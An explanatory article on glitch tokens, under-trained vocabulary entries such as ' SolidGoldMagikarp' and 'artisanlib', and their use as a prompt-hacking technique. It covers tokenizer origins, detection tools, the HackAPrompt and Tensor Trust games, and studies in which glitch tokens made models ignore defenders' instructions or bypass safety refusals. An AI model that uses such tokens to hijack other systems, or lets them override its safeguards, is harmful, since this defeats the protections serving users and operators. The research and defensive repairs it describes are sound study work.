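# Anomalous token attacks: glitch tokens as a prompt-hacking technique

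## What an anomalous token attack is

An anomalous token attack is a proposed way of attacking a large language model through its vocabulary. The attacker writes a prompt containing a token (a unit of text the model processes) that rarely appeared in its training data, and hopes to exploit the model's confused response. In the best-known case, from early 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT treated the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front, as the word "distribute". Users who asked it to repeat the string got "distribute" back. When one user put the string in place of a verb in a question about G. K. Chesterton and the wealth of industrial civilization, ChatGPT treated the question as being about distributing that wealth.

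Researchers call vocabulary entries that behave like SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit user's handle, anomalous tokens or, more often, glitch tokens. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) named the attack and described it as theoretical in an appendix to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, their account of a public hacking contest.

### Tokens, vocabularies and embeddings

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its ID number. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text "Please repeat SolidGoldMagikarp", their tokenizer produces three tokens: "Please", " repeat" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". Many tokens include the space before a word. Without that space, the tokenizer has to build "SolidGoldMagikarp" from smaller pieces. It treats most rare words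 the same way, so it is odd that a seventeen-letter Reddit username has its own token.

The oddity comes from byte-pair encoding (BPE), the usual way to build a vocabulary. BPE starts with single bytes or characters, merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", then "th" and "e" become "the". BPE merges by frequency alone, so a name that recurs often enough in the sample gets its own token, just as a common word does. Successive merges are visible in GPT-2's vocabulary, where " TheNitrome" has the ID 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan", another Reddit handle, has 42,090.

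The model maps each ID to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar embeddings. The model receives only the embedding, not the letters in " SolidGoldMagikarp", so it can spell or repeat the string only if training has taught it how. It may fail to do so when the token was rare or absent in the training text.

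GPT-4 had a similar problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) described in a blog note, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, how the model turned that string into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when told to repeat it. The string, including its leading space, is a single token. Willison suggests that it refers to davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upward together. He notes that the prompt engineer Riley Goodside calls such tokens "glitch tokens".

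### The discovery in January 2023

In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins trace the discovery to January 2023, when they were at SERI-MATS, a training program for AI alignment researchers. They came across the tokens while developing a method that searches for the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen completion. The method depends on neighboring embeddings having related meanings. To check this, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the embeddings of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an open model with the same tokenizer. Most clusters made sense, but when they looked up the token nearest to each cluster's center, the same few strings kept appearing, with no visible connection to the cluster. These strings turned out to lie close to the centroid, or average position, of the whole vocabulary.

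Web searches explained little, so the two researchers asked ChatGPT about the strings and got the "distribute" answer. ChatGPT was changing from day to day and didn't let them control its settings, so they ran systematic tests on an older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta. They wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a given string and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0. At that setting, a model should always pick the most probable next token and so give the same answer to the same prompt.

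The model failed to repeat most of the strange tokens. Sometimes it evaded the request with answers such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." Other times it substituted an unrelated word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline", or spelled out something else letter by letter. A few requests produced insults, such as "You're a jerk." The answers sometimes varied even at temperature 0. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", the model answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

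Failure to repeat the string was a more dependable sign of a glitch token than varying responses or insults. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the variation came from tiny rounding errors, which can change the output when several continuations are almost equally probable. Other users had seen small differences between identical calls on ordinary prompts, so variation alone does not identify a glitch token. The insults seem to have depended on the model. One reader who repeated the tests on ChatGPT got substitutions and answers that broke off early, but no abuse, and got bizarre output only after switching to GPT-3.

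The pair then ran all 50,257 tokens through the repetition test. Simple text matching cleared all but a few thousand, and having ChatGPT repeat the remaining tokens in lists of 50 narrowed these to 374. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused", and later additions brought the list of weird tokens to 141, or roughly 0.3% of the vocabulary. The confused group consisted largely of word fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". There was no sharp line between the groups, and a token's behavior could change over time. ChatGPT first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", then as "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stalled at the opening quotation mark.

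### HackAPrompt and its definition

Glitch tokens went from a curiosity to an attack technique with HackAPrompt, a contest that ran in May and June 2023 and drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. The organizers set ten challenges, most of them modeled on real applications such as a translation bot. Each challenge was a prompt template with a gap where contestants added their own text to make the model output exactly "I have been PWNED" or, in one challenge, reveal a secret key. The target models were GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), and FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google.

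Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days, but nobody solved the last, which allowed only emojis as input. The organizers collected over 600,000 prompts, most of them from a practice page where 7.7% of attempts succeeded. Of the 41,596 prompts in formal submissions, 83.2% succeeded.

Glitch tokens could plausibly have turned up in the contest. Its scoring penalized prompts for their length in tokens, which gave contestants a reason to study tokenizers, and the winning team experimented with keywords and special characters from FlanT5's public token list. Only a few months earlier, text-davinci-003 had been turning " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute". But the winners describe their finds as useful keywords and characters, and give no sign that FlanT5 misread them.

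Schulhoff and colleagues built a taxonomy of 29 techniques by listing every technique they could find in print, removing duplicates and adding new attacks from the contest entries. A technique's inclusion is therefore not evidence that any contestant used it.

The paper uses "prompt hacking" as an umbrella term for prompt injection and jailbreaking. Prompt injection means overriding the original instructions in a prompt with special user input. Jailbreaking means getting a model "to do or say unintended things through prompting". An earlier version of the paper treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection.

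Near the end of their appendix, among the additional categories, Schulhoff and colleagues define anomalous token attacks as "theoretical attacks" that use an anomalous token to induce "unknown and potentially maliciously controllable behaviour in a model". They add that the model usually interprets the token as a different word or misunderstands it completely. Their only example is SolidGoldMagikarp, which they say a recent update to ChatGPT had already fixed. They cite the first report by Rumbelow and Watkins and a paper by van Wyk and colleagues on protecting prompts as intellectual property, but no prompt from the contest.

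The word "controllable" matters in this definition because an attacker needs an effect that is repeatable and useful, such as a leaked prompt or a forbidden answer. If jailbreaking covered any unintended output, a model that answered a polite request with "You're a jerk" would count as jailbroken, and the attack would never have been theoretical. That reading seems too broad, since the user gains nothing from the insult. The "distribute" substitution was repeatable but had no particular use, and the varying answers at temperature 0 were not even repeatable. A stalled reply alone is not a denial of service as Schulhoff and colleagues use the term, which they reserve for attacks that keep other users from the service, for instance by tying it up with very long outputs. They expressly depart from a usage in which it means stopping the model's output.

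The contest data provide little evidence about whether anyone tried the attack. Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the prompts by technique, and its labels agreed with theirs about 75% of the time. Almost every prompt used simple or compound instructions. The paper's text lists commands to ignore earlier instructions as the next most common technique, but the chart's caption lists attacks that continue the sentence the template began. Neither passage mentions anomalous tokens.

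Finding no glitch tokens in that sample would prove little. If one prompt in a thousand contained one, there would be about 600 in the whole contest, and a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them more than a third of the time, even if GPT-4 made no errors. The organizers' own summary of the results, Learn Prompting's *Inside HackAPrompt 1.0* (2024), is perhaps better evidence, because it does not single out anomalous tokens. It lists direct instructions, special cases, obfuscation and recursive attacks as key techniques, and highlights one new discovery, flooding a model's context with text so that it has room for only a short answer.

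### What the attack is not

Several other techniques involve strange-looking text or have "token" in their names, and it is easy to count them as evidence for this one.

Anomalous token attacks are probably most often confused with forged control tokens. Chat models rely on reserved markers that show, for instance, where a user's message ends and the reply begins. An attacker can type text that imitates such a marker, so that the model treats whatever follows as a new message or as an instruction from the application's owner. HackAPrompt's eighth challenge guarded against a related trick by escaping any XML tags in the contestant's text so that they no longer worked as tags. The taxonomy also includes a cruder version, in which a row of dashes seems to end the original instruction. All of these depend on the model having learned thoroughly what a marker or divider means, whereas a glitch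 token has its effect because the model learned almost nothing about it.

Machine-optimized suffixes are more closely related to anomalous token attacks. A program searches for a sequence of tokens that makes a chosen output more likely, and the result often looks like gibberish. The individual tokens can be ordinary, because the effect comes from their combination. One experimenter used a variant of Rumbelow and Watkins's search method to change a few tokens in a paragraph about Covid, which raised the probability that GPT-2 would continue with " 74" above 99.5%. One of the insertions was the word "Majesty", which is not a glitch token. The categories can overlap, because an optimizer can choose a glitch token if it helps. In that case, a further test with the token removed is needed to show whether the glitch token or the optimized combination caused the effect.

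Misspelling and encoding attacks depend on the model recovering the meaning of text that a keyword filter fails to recognize. The attacker writes "bmb" for "bomb", or converts a request into Base64, a scheme that represents data as letters and digits. A glitch token, by contrast, makes the model misread the text. It could also hide a word from a filter. While ChatGPT read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", a filter searching for "distribute" would have let the string through. But an attacker cannot choose which word a glitch token will stand for, so it is a far less useful disguise than a misspelling.

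The contest's "Two Token Attack" is a different technique from an anomalous token attack, despite the similar name. In the second challenge, the template contained a secret key and an instruction never to reveal it. One team extracted the key with a minimal input, and several other teams found the same trick. Schulhoff and colleagues present this as a surprisingly short way to leak a prompt and don't connect it with anomalous tokens. The attack was also not fully reliable. When the researchers later re-ran successful FlanT5-XXL prompts on the same model, almost 10% failed. All the failures were on this challenge, where the system generates a new random key for each run and some prompts could extract only some of the keys.

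## Why a model misreads a glitch token

Most glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Developers build the tokenizer first, often on a fairly small sample, and later train the model on a much larger collection that they may have gathered or cleaned differently. A string that is frequent in the sample but rare in the collection gets a token that hardly ever appears in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for tokens that clearly never occurred in the training data.

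### Where the strings come from

Several of the first known glitch tokens, like " davidjl", came from usernames on Reddit's counting forum. People who searched the web traced many of the others to software-generated text, such as log files from the games Kerbal Space Program and Rocket League, or the page code of an online shop. A program can repeat one variable name thousands of times, often enough for BPE to make it a token.

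A single file can put under-trained tokens in a model's vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, published the data behind their tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace its under-trained tokens to their sources. Several long ones came from one document that repeated a string of dummy Latin to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Some Swiss German words came from one file of solutions to a word game. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for code, attributes 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens to variable names and parts of them. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, two code models with larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens were words or characters from non-Latin scripts.

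BPE also leaves rarely used tokens in the vocabulary, because when it merges two tokens into a longer one, it keeps both originals even if they almost never occur on their own. *LiteToken* (2026) calls these tokens "intermediate merge residues". For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", apparently from the online shop, and also "InstoreAndOnline", "oreAndOnline" and "oreAnd". The tokenizer uses the longest token whenever the full string appears, so the model sees the shorter ones only in the rare text where they occur without the rest.

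OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so outsiders cannot count how often " SolidGoldMagikarp" appeared in it. But other developers have reused the same tokenizers on different data, so their models can be compared. Land and Bartolo tested roughly the thousand most suspicious tokens in each model. They confirmed 67 as under-trained in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and 200 in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, so the name may have appeared in GPT-2's training text often enough for the model to learn it.

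A second tokenizer shows the same pattern. The developers of GPT-NeoX built it on the dataset they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in that model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7, an Allen Institute for AI model that used the same tokenizer but different training data. The models differ in other ways too, but the difference in counts fits the mismatch explanation well.

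### What training does to an unused token

A language model has two tables of embeddings, an input table for reading tokens and an output table for predicting the next one. The model turns the text so far into a vector h (a list of numbers), then scores each token i in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of h and that token's output embedding uᵢ. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1.

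Training proceeds in steps. At each step the model processes a batch of text, and the training program changes every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the prediction error. That direction comes from the gradient, which measures how the error depends on each number. If a token is absent from the batch, its input embedding played no part in the error and its gradient is zero. The only thing that can still change the embedding is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a model's numbers a little at every step:

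e ← (1 − ηλ)e

Here e is the input embedding, η is the learning rate (the size of each step) and λ is the strength of the decay. After n steps without the token, the embedding has (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times its starting length. For example, with made-up values of 0.00001 for ηλ and 100,000 for n, the embedding keeps about 37% of its starting length. If ηλ were ten times larger, it would keep less than 0.01%, and if it were ten times smaller, about 90%. The embedding's direction never changes, and since developers normally start from random numbers, that direction carries no information about the string.

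Land and Bartolo found that the embeddings of untrained tokens reflect how developers applied weight decay. In OLMo v1.7, weight decay applies to the whole input embedding table, and untrained tokens have embeddings close to zero. In GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models, it applies only to the weights used in a given step, so an unused embedding keeps its low starting length. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay. These cases can be hard to tell apart from outside. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, the blogger fi-le reported about 936 tokens with very short embeddings in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and suggested that weight decay had shrunk them. A commenter objected that developers usually exempt embeddings from weight decay. The short embeddings are compatible with either view, because they could also have started short and stayed that way.

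The output embedding of an unused token does move. For each prediction, the usual training error is −log p for the token that actually came next. The gradient of this error with respect to uᵢ is pᵢh when token i was the wrong answer, and (pᵢ − 1)h when it was the right one. An unused token is never the right answer, so every prediction changes its output embedding in the same way (leaving aside weight decay and the optimizer's rescaling):

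uᵢ ← uᵢ − ηpᵢh

Each step pushes uᵢ away from the current h, and over many steps this adds up to a push away from the average h. The push weakens as pᵢ approaches zero. All unused tokens receive almost the same pushes, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo interpret this shared direction as a way to give very low scores to every token that is never correct. In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, an unused token's input embedding therefore carries almost no information about the string, and its output embedding makes the model very unlikely to produce the token even when someone asks for it.

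Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, use a single table for both purposes, which is called tying the embeddings. The output push then also moves the vector that the model reads, so unused tokens drift from their random starting directions toward a shared one. *To See the Unseen* (2026), a paper on symbolic reasoning, found that the embeddings of unused tokens resembled one another more than those of 100 randomly chosen used tokens did in all four Gemma models it measured, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The effect was stronger in models whose embeddings had fewer dimensions. The similarity may make these tokens hard to tell apart. A model fine-tuned on a task with letters or adjectives as symbols reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps, but it took about 5,000 steps with unused tokens.

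### How the model responds

A model's vector for a token it rarely saw in training has little or no meaning. The model still has to predict what comes next, so it relies on the rest of the prompt. When asked to repeat a string, it produces a string in quotation marks that fits the context. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao et al., 2026) shows Llama 2 answering "hello world" when told to repeat "Mediabestanden", a Dutch word for media files.

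Unusual spelling alone does not explain these failures, since a model can repeat nonsense strings it has no single token for. Rumbelow and Watkins gave three models a few examples of correct repetition and then a new string to repeat. GPT-J repeated all 100 random English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. The tokenizer split the nonsense strings into familiar pieces, which the model could copy one at a time.

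One reader of the same post gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state, and asked for a sentence with a translation. The sentence began "I am a powerful being". The same prompt without the glitch tokens produced "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential", so most of the apparent message had come from the wording of the question.

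Some glitch tokens do have a learned meaning, however. When a reader asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, it listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin". The model had evidently seen this token often enough to learn its subject. For SolidGoldMagikarp it listed "Disperse", "Allocate" and other near-synonyms of "distribute". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but mistakes "fortawesome", which is one token, for a game about building forts.

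It is harder to explain why a model gives a particular wrong answer. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of their many thousands of GPT-3 completions contained " newcom", an ordinary token that is part of "newcomer". GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no such tendency. The researchers guessed that " newcom" had a privileged position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they could not check because OpenAI had not published them.

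### Do glitch tokens lie at the center?

Glitch tokens can be close to the average position of all embeddings in one model and far from it in another, which complicates the idea that being near this center causes the misreading. Rumbelow and Watkins found their first glitch tokens near the center. They measured " TheNitrome" at 1.54 units from it in the smallest GPT-2, compared with an average of 3.39 for the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 XL, the same token was 3.32 units away and the average was 1.84. The tokens closest to the center of GPT-2 XL were common words such as " It" and " That", while glitch tokens tended to be as far away as possible.

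GPT-2 XL also repeated 43 of the 85 glitch tokens correctly, compared with 18 for the smallest GPT-2. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore wondered whether closeness to the center made repetition harder. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only three models, which also differ in size, training and use of tied embeddings. They also suggested that glitch tokens stay near their starting positions. This fits GPT-J, which has separate input and output embedding tables. It fits GPT-2 less well, because its embeddings are tied, so training updates from the output side move even tokens that never occur.

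The center does help to explain how the tokens were found. If most embeddings have length ρ and point in unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, any two of them are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem they are about ρ√2, or 1.41ρ, apart. A very short embedding lies near the origin, only about ρ from each of them, so it is closer to almost every token than any ordinary token is. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found such a "hub" of short embeddings in most of the eleven models he examined, including recent ones such as Kimi K3 and GLM-4.7. The three models without an unusually short group all had tied embeddings. Quemy tentatively suggests that this is because tied embeddings change at every training step, whereas a separate input embedding changes only when its token occurs.

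A short embedding does not prove that a token lacked training. In two small Pythia models, the shortest tenth of the embeddings had moved as far from their starting positions as the rest. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shortest embeddings tended to belong to frequent tokens.

### Detection from embeddings

Land and Bartolo turned the training mathematics into a search method. For models with separate tables, they rank tokens by the length of their input embeddings, with the shortest first. For models with tied embeddings, they take some tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers add as spares, and average their embeddings to get a reference vector r. They then rank every token by its cosine distance from r:

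C(u, r) = 1 − (u · r) / (‖u‖ ‖r‖)

The distance is 0 when an embedding points in the same direction as the reference and 1 when the two are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. The method needs reliable examples of unused tokens. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenizers, created its own by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data.

The ranking yields only candidates, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% by prompting the model with repetitive text that should make it very likely to produce each token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. They could check the method thoroughly on OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, and found that the rankings closely followed how often each token occurred in training. When they prompted the model with 49,575 tokens, they confirmed 191, of which 175 were among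 the 993 candidates. Across all the models, the confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed that glitch tokens cluster in embedding space. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links neighboring tokens into a graph, divides the graph into clusters, and repeatedly tests clusters to narrow down the candidates. They also classified the errors that glitch tokens cause. Some answers contain only a small spelling change, as when a Llama 2 model changed one German word, "wurden", to another, "werden". In other cases the model makes up an unrelated answer or repeats the question.

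### Detection from behavior

Embedding methods can miss a glitch token whose embedding looks normal. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines the model's attention scores and the activity of its middle layers. It trains a classifier on a small sample of hand-labeled glitch tokens.

GlitchMiner needs no labeled sample and relies on the model's uncertainty. It asks the model to repeat a token, supplies the opening of the reply, and measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

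H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Calculating it for every token would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts from one token and uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of that token's 32 nearest neighbors in embedding space. It tests the eight with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and repeats. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in all three test prompts.

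Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ten models, allowing each method to test 2,000 tokens per model. GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens on average, Land and Bartolo's method 886 and GlitchHunter only 83. GlitchMiner's advantage over Land and Bartolo's method varied by model, and on Qwen2.5 their method did slightly better. On Llama 2, GlitchMiner found 532 and the ranking by embedding length found 186, so at least 346 tokens failed all three repetition prompts even though their embeddings were not among the 2,000 shortest.

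*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* by Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a test in which the model must repeat a token, spell it character by character, and count its characters. Li and colleagues had already used these three tasks, but GlitchQuiz adds more varied prompts. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues ran the three tasks on whole vocabularies and labeled a token a glitch if the model failed any of them.

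### "Glitch" and "under-trained"

The number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on the test. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both have vocabularies of 128,256 tokens, and three research groups have tested versions with 8 billion parameters.

| Study | Criterion | Tokens tested | Tokens found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo (Llama 3) | Probability below 1% in all repetition prompts | 2,540 with the shortest embeddings | 556 |
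| Wu and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | Fails all three repetition prompts | 2,000 chosen by entropy search | 1,164 |
| Tang and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | Fails the repetition task | Whole vocabulary | 11,733 |
| Tang and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | Fails repetition or spelling | Whole vocabulary | 16,579 |
| Tang and colleagues (Llama 3.1) | Fails repetition, spelling or length | Whole vocabulary | 22,026 |

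The first two counts would probably rise if the researchers tested more tokens, but they also depend on the criteria. Land and Bartolo's rule does not confirm a token as under-trained if the model repeats it with a probability of 5%, whereas *GlitchPatch* counts the same token as a failure if the model prefers any other answer. Spelling and counting are also difficult for a model that doesn't receive individual letters as input, even when it interprets the word correctly.

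Part of the larger count seems to reflect the model's general ability. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has the same vocabulary, failed on 15,878 tokens, about 6,100 fewer than the smaller model. Half of that difference came from tokens that failed only the length task. Tang and colleagues consider the failures largely specific to certain tokens because models pass the length task on at least 80% of each vocabulary. That seems right, but a token can be hard to count for reasons other than rarity, such as being long.

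"Glitch token" describes how a token behaves on a particular test, while "under-trained" refers to its training history, so a token can be one without the other. GPT-2 XL correctly repeated half of a list of well-known glitch tokens, and Land and Bartolo usually confirmed only 5–50% of their candidate under-trained tokens. A token can also fail a test without being under-trained. Land and Bartolo describe models that fail a repetition test because they tend to translate foreign words into English.

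### Incomplete characters

A second cause of glitches is the way computers store text. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter but two to four for most other characters. The Chinese characters 中 and 丰, for example, take three bytes each and share the first two. Many tokenizers apply BPE to bytes, so they can create a token that holds those two bytes and leaves the third to the next token. Such a token is unreadable until the next one completes the character.

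Some of these tokens are also under-trained, because BPE leaves behind fragments of characters as well as words. But an incomplete token that is common in training can still cause trouble, because it may have appeared there only before a few continuations. Jang and colleagues (2025) described this weakness in a paper on "improbable bigrams", unlikely pairs of incomplete tokens. The length of a token's embedding is a poor guide to this weakness, which depends on how the tokens are paired.

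Standard detection methods mostly skip these cases. Land and Bartolo's search and GlitchMiner both exclude tokens that cannot be decoded into text, because it is hard to ask a model to repeat half a character. *GlitchPatch* includes them and, where necessary, has the model spell and count bytes instead of characters, but it tests each token separately. A test for improbable pairs would have many more inputs to cover, because a thousand incomplete tokens can form a million ordered pairs, although many of those would not produce valid text.

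## Evidence that glitch tokens help an attacker

A glitch token helps an attacker only if a prompt containing it gets a useful result more often than the same prompt without it. A model that cannot repeat a word is not necessarily easy to attack. Researchers have linked glitch tokens to ignored instructions, which are the aim of prompt injection, and to unsafe answers, which are the aim of most jailbreaks. They have also linked the tokens to garbled copying and to output that runs on or breaks off. These are mostly reliability problems, though an attacker might find a use for them.

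### Ignored instructions

The best evidence of people attacking a model with a glitch token comes from an online game. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2023) describes a simulated bank where each player protects an account with written instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instructions, placed before and after the visitor's text, tell the model to reply "access granted" only when the visitor enters a secret code. Attackers, who can't see the code or the instructions, submit their own text and steal part of the balance if the model replies with exactly "access granted". Some attacks make the model grant access directly (hijacking), while others get it to reveal the code, which the attacker then enters (extraction).

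Players found that adding the token "artisanlib" could make an attack more effective. Martin Fell had already included it in a public list of strings that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat. According to Toyer and colleagues, the token often caused the model to ignore the defender's opening or closing instructions, or undermined them in other "surprising and useful ways". The trick spread rapidly among players a few weeks into the game.

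Tensor Trust shows the attack working in practice, though HackAPrompt's organizers called it "theoretical" that same year. Players could use the effect to win play money, and many could reproduce it against instructions they had never seen.

How much the token helped is less clear. Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 distinct successful attacks into strategies using a topic model, a program that groups texts by the tokens they share. It assigned 83 attacks, about 2%, to the "artisanlib" group, compared with 374 that asked for access or for the instructions and 304 that began with long runs of repeated characters. Toyer and colleagues call these counts "very rough estimates". The program placed an attack in a group only if it gave that group a probability of at least one half, so the "artisanlib" count could have missed an attack that combined the token with a long role-play. More than half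 of the attacks fell into none of the 16 named strategies.

The 83 attacks also do not give a success rate, because the collection includes only texts that worked. If players had made 400 attempts to get those 83 successes, the rate would be 21%, but with 4,000 attempts it would be 2%. The average for the whole game was 7.9%, according to *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyzed 415,644 attacks on other players' accounts.

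Even a high success rate would not prove that the token was responsible, since the players who knew about it may have been more skilled or combined it with other tricks. A better test would run the same attacks with and without the token against the same defenses, but Toyer and colleagues report no such comparison. Their printed example of this strategy is just the token repeated several times, which suggests that it could work without other instructions. But repeating ordinary characters also worked in the game.

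The way attacks spread provides some indirect evidence. The game showed players the full text of every attack on their account, along with the model's reply and the result. Chen and colleagues found that within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defense, but only 0.03% of comparable texts then in circulation that had not reached them. They rarely copied near misses, in which the reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words. These figures cover attacks in general, but they suggest that players copied what worked, so "artisanlib" probably didn't spread just because it was fashionable. However, players often copied whole texts, and a useless part of a text can spread along with an effective one.

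There is little evidence that the trick worked beyond GPT-3.5 Turbo. Toyer and colleagues built a benchmark from the game's attacks, on which GPT-4 resisted 84.3% of hijacking attempts and GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 18.4%. They speculate that GPT-4 was less vulnerable to known weaknesses such as "artisanlib", but they give no separate score for attacks containing it. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored low partly because the benchmark included only attacks that fooled at least two of three models, and it was one of the three. Toyer and colleagues also tried strategies from the game on real chatbots and writing assistants, but none of the attacks they print from those trials uses the token.

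### Unsafe answers

According to *Nokens*, an early research proposal on the forum LessWrong, another of GPT-3's glitch tokens, " petertodd", was the simplest known way, before it was patched, to bring out behavior that ChatGPT's training was meant to remove.

The strongest claims come from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), in which Tang and colleagues report that simple uses of glitch tokens readily bypassed language models' safety mechanisms. Across the models they evaluated, the average rate of unsafe output was 96.36%, and it fell to 2.87% after they repaired the tokens' embeddings with a method called GlitchEdit. They found that the risk extended to other model families and tokenizers, to commercial systems, and to moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content. They disclosed the findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

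The before-and-after comparison suggests that the tokens' embeddings caused most of the unsafe output. It doesn't show how often the models would have answered the same requests without a glitch token, which is what an attacker would care about.

A second test, from largely the same team, gives much lower figures. In *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three open models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in every request. They then repeated the test with four repairs. GlitchProber corrects the model's internal activity, GlitchEdit changes embeddings, GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component, and GlitchPatch replaces the glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether each output was unsafe.

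| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

The GlitchPatch column is the closest thing to a control, because the text of the request and the strange string stays identical and only the tokens that represent the string change. The unsafe rate still fell by about three quarters, which neither the topic of the request nor the odd look of the string can explain. Most of the difference must come from how the model handles that one glitch token.

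The control is imperfect, partly because some glitch tokens had no usable replacement and went into the model unchanged. For Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch had replacements for 89.2% of the glitch tokens. If the unchanged requests were still unsafe 22.1% of the time, they would account for about 2.4 of the 4.9 percentage points in the table, and the changed requests would have an unsafe rate of only about 2.8%. On this assumption, the table understates the effect of the glitch tokens.

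Other problems could bias the comparison in either direction. GlitchPatch searches for a split of the string that helps the model repeat, spell and count it correctly. But the tokenizer would not normally produce that split, and unusual splits of a harmful request can by themselves get past a model's refusals. The judge also makes errors. It agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100 outputs, so its mistakes could make up a good part of the remaining 6.1%.

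Tang and colleagues report no results for the same requests without the glitch token, or with an ordinary rare word in its place. Without the first comparison, it is unclear how much a glitch token adds to the risk of a plain harmful request. The second would show whether any odd insertion has a similar effect. This is a real possibility, because even an extra space at the end of the input can make some open models answer unsafely. The low rate after re-splitting makes this less likely here, but a direct test would be easy to run.

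The result is also relevant to the claim that glitch tokens transfer between tokenizers. A string that is a single token in one model's vocabulary is often several ordinary tokens in another's. If splitting the string removes most of the danger in one model, it should usually do so in another. The transfer that Tang and colleagues found may therefore involve strings that are glitch tokens in several vocabularies, or prompts that work for other reasons.

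### Why 96% and 23% differ

Tang and colleagues say the 23.4% rate reproduces earlier findings. The effect is in the same direction, but the earlier rate was about four times higher. Different models and requests could explain some of the gap, as could three features of the tests.

The choice of tokens is a likely cause of the gap between the two tests. The later test drew tokens at random from everything that failed a repetition, spelling or length test, so it included many mild cases. Tokens that failed only the length test cannot explain the whole gap. They made up between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in the three models, and even if all of them were harmless, the unsafe rate for the others would be only about 44% in Mistral-7B, 27% in Qwen3.8-27B and 20% in Llama-3.1-70B. For token choice to explain the rest, the earlier test would have had to favor especially disruptive tokens, as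 an attacker would.

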